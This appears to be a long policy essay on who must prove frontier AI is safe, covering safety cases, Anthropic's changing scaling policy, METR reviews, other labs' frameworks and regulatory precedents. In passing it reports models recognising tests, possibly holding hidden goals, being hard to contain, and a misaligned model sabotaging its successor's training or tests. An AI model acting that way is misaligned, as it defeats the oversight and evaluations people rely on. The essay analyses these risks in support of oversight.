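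The Nimrod suggests that safety cases can be bad, especially when the people writing them want a particular answer. Anthropic's experience is more encouraging. Bowman says its work on Opus 4 revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, though two or three of the arguments depended on those permissions. A separate team at Anthropic wrote a critique, and METR reviewed the result from outside. Writing a safety case can evidently help people find faults, at least when they know somebody else will look for the ones they miss.

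Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce convincing cases in time. If AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work arrives within four years, Greenblatt thinks companies have less than a 20% chance of making a strong case that it poses less than a 0.25% risk of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments and rule out hidden dangerous goals. Even if nearly all the evidence were favourable, Greenblatt might still see a 3% chance of such goals, and would need other evidence to reduce the risk another twelvefold.

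These are one person's judgements, but experience so far supports some of the pessimism. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and took about six months to finish its first analysis of the sabotage risk. Bowman expects later analyses to be faster because the team can reuse much of the work. They would have to be much faster to inform a release, because one new version of Mythos Preview made a simulated attack obsolete as a safety test within a month.

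Feakins and colleagues instead object that AI safety cases mostly try to justify a finished model. In other industries, work on the safety case begins before anyone builds the system and continues until it goes out of use. People trust a new aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during test flights. For AI, these decisions would include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning people cannot read.

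Both of the main 2024 proposals mention decisions during development, but Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment, which leaves out some important risks. A company's own staff may use a model for months before any customer does, and a thief could steal it at any time, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out. The July incident happened during a test with safeguards turned off, which a safety case about ordinary customers would not cover.

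Evidence about how a model was developed could also help when the model can recognise that it is being tested. A reader of Akash's 2023 post suggested that it may be easier to avoid creating a deceptive model than to catch one. If regulators accepted only test results, developers would have little reason to work on avoiding deception. But AI developers often have to train a model to find out what a change does, whereas aircraft engineers can calculate how a change to a wing will affect the aircraft. A safety case that covered a model's whole life would be more complete, but for now it would still depend heavily on tests.

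### Does demanding proof amount to a ban?

Another reader of Akash's post argued that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a rule requiring one would ban AI development. The reader thought anyone who wants a ban should say so openly. A looser rule might be little better, because companies might write six-thousand-page documents that only firms with compliance departments could afford to produce, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

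If "proof" means certainty, the objection that developers cannot prove safety is correct, and it applies to aircraft and medicines too. One answer is to ask for evidence that meets a stated standard. A third reader preferred the term "burden of evidence", and expected it to mean that a company had made a certain amount of effort to find problems and found none. Such a report could be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how many trials the company ran and how closely they resembled real use. Regulators would have to specify both beforehand.

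The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that the word "safe" has no clear meaning for AI without a specified standard. An engineer can say that a load-bearing bar has passed a test because somebody has specified the load, the temperature and how far the bar may deviate. But a clear standard can still be impossible to meet. If regulators demanded 99.9% confidence that the yearly risk of a catastrophe was below 1 in 10 million, they would in effect ban any model that might be capable of causing one.

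Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers can also reply that the demands should grow with a model's abilities. The limit on risk can stay the same, because a weak model meets it easily. Nobody needs 30 million trials to show that a spam filter will not take over a country. Most AI would pass with little effort, so the rule would not ban AI in general. This reply is less help to the developers of the most capable models, who are the rule's target. As the argument that a model is unable to cause harm fails for one danger after another, they have to rely on arguments about control and trustworthiness, which are much harder to establish.

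A developer in that position can still narrow its claim, because a safety case covers a particular use in a particular setting. Mythos 5 failed badly with open internet access and no safeguards, but on a sealed network it could not have reached the maintainer. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Developers could also release a model only to vetted customers, or without the ability to act on its own. Narrowing the claim helps much less with dangers that exist before release, such as theft or misuse by the developer's own staff.

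If a developer can't make a case even for a narrow use, supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers can say that a halt is the right result. Dam regulations stop an engineer who can't show that a particular dam will hold, but that doesn't make them a ban on dams. This is a good argument when there is a credible danger of catastrophe and the losses from a halt would be small by comparison. The analogy is imperfect, though, because engineers know how to build a dam that passes.

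Greenblatt objects that a halt by one company could increase the overall risk. A developer that is more careful than its rivals could use its powerful models for safety research, and if it stopped, less careful developers would take the lead. Greenblatt also doubts that any company would halt just because it could not make a strong case. Both points are reasons not to rely on voluntary halts, but they are much weaker objections to a rule that binds all the leading developers, although such a rule would still not cover developers beyond its reach.

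Together, the three replies refute the claim that the burden of proof would ban AI, but they don't rule out that it would stop some of the most capable systems. Supporters of the rule should openly acknowledge that a regulator that set a strict limit for catastrophic risks today would probably have to refuse at least some uses of the strongest models, perhaps for years.

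## What do AI companies' own policies require them to show?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no law required one. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. In such a framework, a company lists the dangers it will look for, what it must show before going ahead, and who decides whether it has done so. Anthropic's is the best documented, because the company keeps old versions online and has let outsiders review how it applies the policy.

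### The promise up to version 2.2

Up to version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. From version 2.0 onwards, it also required Anthropic to treat a model as over a danger threshold unless staff could show otherwise. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections under this rule.

The policy also covered misalignment. Before training or deploying a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case", in effect a safety case, that identified the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

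Anthropic never formally had to write such a report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report as practice and concluded that the risk from the company's models that summer was very low but not fully negligible. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold that would have required a report. It said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, and it abolished the threshold two weeks later.

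The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reasonable explanation: the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. But a company that can adjust a standard a week before having to meet it doesn't bear a very heavy burden of proof.

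### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demand for proof is now one of the industry recommendations, which say that at each threshold a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

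Anthropic's main duty under its own policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the remaining risk from each threat and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic also promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse and to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are public goals and not hard commitments.

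Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. The table compares what versions 2.2 and 3.4 require when AI dramatically accelerates AI research, the most serious threshold in both.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell whether the threshold has been crossed | Act as though it has | It counts as crossed once Anthropic determines that it has |
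| Security | At least enough to stop theft by a state | Ambitious research projects aimed at such security |
| Argument for safety | An affirmative case, probably | A risk report, with outside review |
| Safeguards are not ready | Restrict the model or find another way to make the risk acceptable | No automatic consequence |

The first row matters most for the burden of proof. Under version 2.2 doubt counted against the model, and under version 3.4 it doesn't.

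Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, or one in which Anthropic doesn't know how its rivals are doing. Since leading developers keep their strongest models to themselves, the evidence will often be unclear, and Anthropic may then go ahead.

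### Karnofsky's two reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, began by arguing that competitors would not stop. If Anthropic paused alone, he said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

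Karnofsky's other reason, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is that the company's assessors had an incentive to find that no model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one could force the company into very expensive security work or even a pause. Karnofsky thought no one could achieve some of the required security. When an honest finding has such severe consequences, assessors will tend to report dishonestly, or at least interpret ambiguous data in the company's favour.

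The competitor argument is a good reason to change the default, but a much weaker reason to drop the duty to make the case. Anthropic could have kept a binding requirement to publish an affirmative case or state publicly that it could not make one, and gone ahead either way. Writing the document would not have made it lose the race. The new policy meets part of this requirement, since the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

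The incentive argument supports the change more directly, but it also gives reason to doubt the old system. If assessors were under pressure to find that no threshold had been crossed, outsiders should discount their findings, including the one about Opus 4.6 two weeks before the rewrite. A less charitable reading, which is compatible with this one, is that Anthropic removed the requirement for an affirmative case just as it was about to need one.

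### Who checks the company?

Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with an unacceptable risk. A pause would also have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, and a report in which the company calls the risk too high but defends the release would not have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for very capable models.

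They ended up more positive because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their most lasting complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "effectively grading its own homework".

Version 3.4 requires outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. The officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report. The written terms of a required review are good. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost unredacted report, and they can publish anything except confidential information.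 At least 200 employees must also receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading.

Letting a company judge whether it has met its own safety goals does less harm when the goals are specific. One goal on Anthropic's safety roadmap was to develop an internal method for bypassing the company's weapons filters that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September and declared the goal met on October 6, almost three months early. An outsider with the data could check that claim much more easily than a claim that the risk from misalignment is "low".

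### The August 2026 risk report

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, which was 186 pages long and raised the risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident than before because models had reached the top of its best tests.

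The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the structure of a safety case, with eight main claims. The central claim is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately used bad training processes, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. By its own estimate, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. If that means a 60% chance, the safeguards remove 60% of the danger, and the rest of the reassurance has to come from the claim that the misalignment doesn't exist. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the behavioural evidence in particular.

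This covers much of what an affirmative case would have covered, so the practice of making arguments continues after the rewrite, but failing to make a good one no longer has a consequence.

METR reviewed parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers should take into account that Anthropic could have vetoed what they wrote.

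METR had much better access for its review of automated research, including unpublished data and interviews with staff. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written that progress was speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public statement was true, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by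 July.

### The threshold announcement of November 10

The threshold concerns the speed of progress, not the output of individual researchers. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, which is a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling, if AI's own work plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration. (A model that could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet it.)

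In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress doubles. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI merely restored the old speed, the threshold would not be met. The company reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might well stay steady. This is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of a company's research before any of the extra precautions apply.

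METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Some experts had expected far less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

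A range from 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below 2, so whether Anthropic counted as having crossed the threshold depended on the burden of proof. Under the default in version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to act as though it had crossed. Under version 3.4, it didn't have to do anything until it decided whether it had. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published evidence on November 6 that the threshold had probably been crossed already.

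In October, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10, in a filing for its planned public sale of shares, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than by what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about a trend.

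Acting on expectations is sensible here. Test scores show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't examine forecasts as they can scores, and Anthropic's redactions include its forecasts. It has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's point about incentives. Anthropic declared that a serious threshold had been met, on uncertain evidence, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop anything. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be frank. METR had just published an estimate of about two, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued.

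### What has Anthropic argued since?

The filing contained no new argument for safety. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Its last full argument before the announcement was the August report, which covers the models it had in July. Under the policy, the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

It is unclear whether the announcement makes outside review of that report compulsory. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes review by at least one disinterested expert party. But the detailed rule applies to reports on models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold because of models it expects to build. A company that wanted to avoid a review could probably argue that the rule doesn't apply. So far, Anthropic has instead brought in outside evaluators and given them access similar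 to that of its employees.

Its chief executive comes nearest to offering an argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Amodei considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but wants to slow it down and proposes legislation to do so.

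Amodei adds that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This places the burden of proof very differently from the 2025 policy, in which the company promised not to go ahead unless it had made the risk acceptable. Now it promises to stop if it becomes convinced that safety is impossible, and in Karnofsky's grey zone nobody would be convinced of that. The essay explains why Anthropic thinks a careful developer can succeed, but it doesn't show that the next model will be safe.

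On November 30, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy did not require this. A pause costs revenue, so it is better evidence of real concern than another report would be. It does less to address the danger that the November threshold is meant to catch, because AI speeds up research inside the company whether or not customers can use it.

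### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks look stricter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* asks for a safety case whenever a model reaches one of several critical capability levels. Companies change these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

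| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it show? | How large it thinks the risk is and why the benefits justify it | That safeguards are adequate for the model's capability level | That it has dealt with the risk at each critical level reached |
| To whom? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board, the trust and outside reviewers | An internal safety group, which advises the company's leaders; a board committee oversees them | An internal governance body |
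| To what standard? | Benefits justify the risk | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised | Risk reduced to an acceptable level |
| What if it cannot? | No automatic consequence, except in the two situations that depend on competitors | No release; at the Critical level, no further development | No release |

On paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still bear the burden of proof, while Anthropic usually doesn't. The difference is smaller in practice. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. A footnote in Anthropic's old policy was similar. None of the three companies gives a number for the risk it will accept, so each can decide what "sufficiently" or "acceptable" means after seeing its own results. Google DeepMind's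 inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same weakness, since it never defined severe harm.

In all three companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. A strict default does little to constrain a company if those same executives can always conclude that the company has met it. Anthropic's rule is weaker, but outsiders get more information and can at least see where METR disagreed. None of the three policies combines the automatic consequence with the outside review, as an ideal policy would.

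### Staff who doubt their own models

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

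The word "many" in the Axios story doesn't establish how many employees are worried, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But these employees have seen the models, and most of them would presumably gain from a successful release, so their doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. If staff views can support a claim that a model is safe enough, they can also count against such a claim. A proper anonymous survey, published with the next risk report, would cost little and give outsiders much more information than the Axios story.

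Axios also found staff debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios, correctly, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A misaligned model used for research could sabotage the training of its successor or the tests meant to catch it. The companies' frameworks cover this risk unevenly. Google DeepMind's requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its levels for automating AI research. OpenAI's requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, except for security against theft, which it requires from the High level. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, so its staff may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

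## What do regulators and laws require developers to show?

The law binds a company more firmly than its own safety policy, which it can rewrite when a promise becomes inconvenient. In several dangerous industries, a company must convince a regulator that a product or facility is safe before selling or operating it. Most AI laws in force at the end of 2026 require much less, though some bills before the US Congress would require nearly as much as those industries face.

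### Medicines, reactors and aircraft

A 1938 American law required the maker of a new drug to submit evidence of its safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but allowed the maker to start selling it after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey thought the safety data were insufficient and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

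In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The drug's maker must also provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. This rule harms patients when approval is slow, but the FDA no longer has to make a case against a doubtful drug to keep it off the market.

The rule for trials is more lenient, because nobody can produce the evidence without giving the drug to people. A company may start a trial 30 days after sending the FDA its plan, unless the FDA objects. Trials also leave some doubt. If 3,000 patients take a drug and it kills none of them, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The FDA can accept this uncertainty if the benefit is large enough, and it can withdraw the drug later.

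An applicant for an American reactor licence must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. To obtain a hearing, opponents must first make what amounts to a triggering case, by identifying a specific dispute and supporting it with facts or expert opinion. The applicant then bears the burden of proof on that dispute.

The commission's guideline is that an accident should damage a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate the rate for each design from the failure rates of its parts, and the operating record provides a rough check. Reactors worldwide have now run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. That rate, one per 4,000 years, is above the guideline, although these were old designs and four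 of the five were outside the United States.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects airliner manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of any system is "extremely improbable", which it interprets as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. A direct test would take 3 billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers combine tests of components with calculations about how those components could fail together.

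Once an aircraft is in service, the burden moves to the regulator. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash followed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. Two days after the crash, the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so, but it grounded the aircraft a day later. Boeing then had to show that its repairs worked, which took 20 months. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers even faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

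### Two ways to regulate chemicals

The EU and the United States long took opposite approaches to chemicals. Under the EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, on the principle of "no data, no market". Larger tonnages require more data. For the most worrying substances, the company may also have to show that it controls the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. In some cases REACH puts the burden on authorities, who must show an unacceptable risk before they restrict other substances.

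The original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a review. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before producing a new chemical, but did not have to run any safety tests. It could start production after 90 days if the EPA did not act. The EPA could order tests of a chemical, but usually only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to show without tests.

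The US Toxic Substances Control Act originally required the EPA to have substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk before it could ban a chemical, and to choose the least burdensome remedy. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. If the EPA could not meet this standard for asbestos, which scientists had known for decades to be deadly, it would have little chance of meeting it for a danger that nobody has observed. Congress amended the law in 2016, and the EPA must now decide on each new chemical before production starts.

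| | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If the question stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines since 1962 | Company: the drug is safe and works | FDA | Substantial evidence that it works; benefits outweigh risks | No sale |
| US nuclear plants | Applicant: the plant protects the public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reasonable assurance | No licence |
| US airliners | Manufacturer: the design meets safety rules | FAA | Catastrophic failure extremely improbable | No certificate |
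| EU chemicals (REACH) | Company: safety data, and sometimes control of the risks | EU authorities | Depends on tonnage and hazard | No sale without data; otherwise usually stays on sale |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | EPA: the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Courts, if a company sues | Substantial evidence, least burdensome remedy | Stays on sale |

Most of these regulators can demand trials or draw on years of operating experience. A regulator of frontier AI can do both for ordinary failures but neither for the loss of human control. Copying drug law's burden of proof would therefore not give it the kind of evidence that makes drug law workable.

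### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands unless the European Commission accepts the argument. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release it.

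A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A company that signs it promises to report to the Commission's AI Office on why each model's risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with the model only if they are. This formally puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer defines "acceptable" in its own framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

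Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or withdraw a model where necessary. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a "concrete identifiable risk". The EU therefore comes close to shifting the burden of proof to the provider once the Commission has established serious grounds for concern, but the shift will often come after release, when people may already depend on the model.

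California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The law makes a company's voluntary policy legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can change the policy if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its affirmative case.

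New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even under that ban, the state would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable. Illinois has since enacted a law of the same type, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

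Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York define a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do. In California, that harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a model that contributed to a thousand deaths in separate incidents would not necessarily meet the definition.

None of these laws requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, but they produce evidence, which is useful when nobody knows how large a risk is.

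### Licensing without a statute

No US federal statute requires approval for a frontier model, but for part of 2026 the government acted as though one did. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and federal agencies. The order said it created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department did this after researchers found ways round the models' safeguards, using an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

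On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that cooperation was by then voluntary "in name only." The administration reportedly finished its framework for such cases in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

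The developers bore the burden of proof in the sense that they had to satisfy officials before a broad release, but there was no published standard. The one clear advantage was speed, since the government acted within days, while the EPA spent a decade on asbestos. The think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Its worry about secret favouritism is plausible, because Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February.

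### Three bills

Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most closely resembles drug law. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the model. If the regulator could not decide, the model would stay unreleased.

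The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, but the sponsors reserve it for serious and immediate danger, so the burden of proof would be on the government during those 18 months.

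SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents happened during development and testing, stages that a rule about release would not cover. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Drug law covers testing too, because the FDA reviews the plan for a trial as well as the application to sell the drug.

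The third bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the least demanding. Its July version requires large developers to write a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also need an assessment by a government-licensed private verifier. The verifier judges whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

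This test is close to the threshold formula from earlier, and its results differ greatly between catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 10 deaths a year, or $100 million at $10 million a life, and a popular model could easily be worth more. If the accident would kill all eight billion people, even a 1 in 100,000 chance means 80,000 expected deaths, or $800 billion. The test is reasonable in principle, but the result depends on a probability that the verifier may have no way to estimate.

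The bill also puts a burden of proof on the verifiers. If models that a verifier has verified turn out not to meet the standard, the government must revoke the verifier's licence unless the verifier can show that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to make it. This gives verifiers a reason to report their doubts, which counteracts the temptation to please a paying client.

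Under the July text, the developer still decides whether to release a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart" with an emergency power attached. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Commerce Secretary could use that power to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating an order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards.

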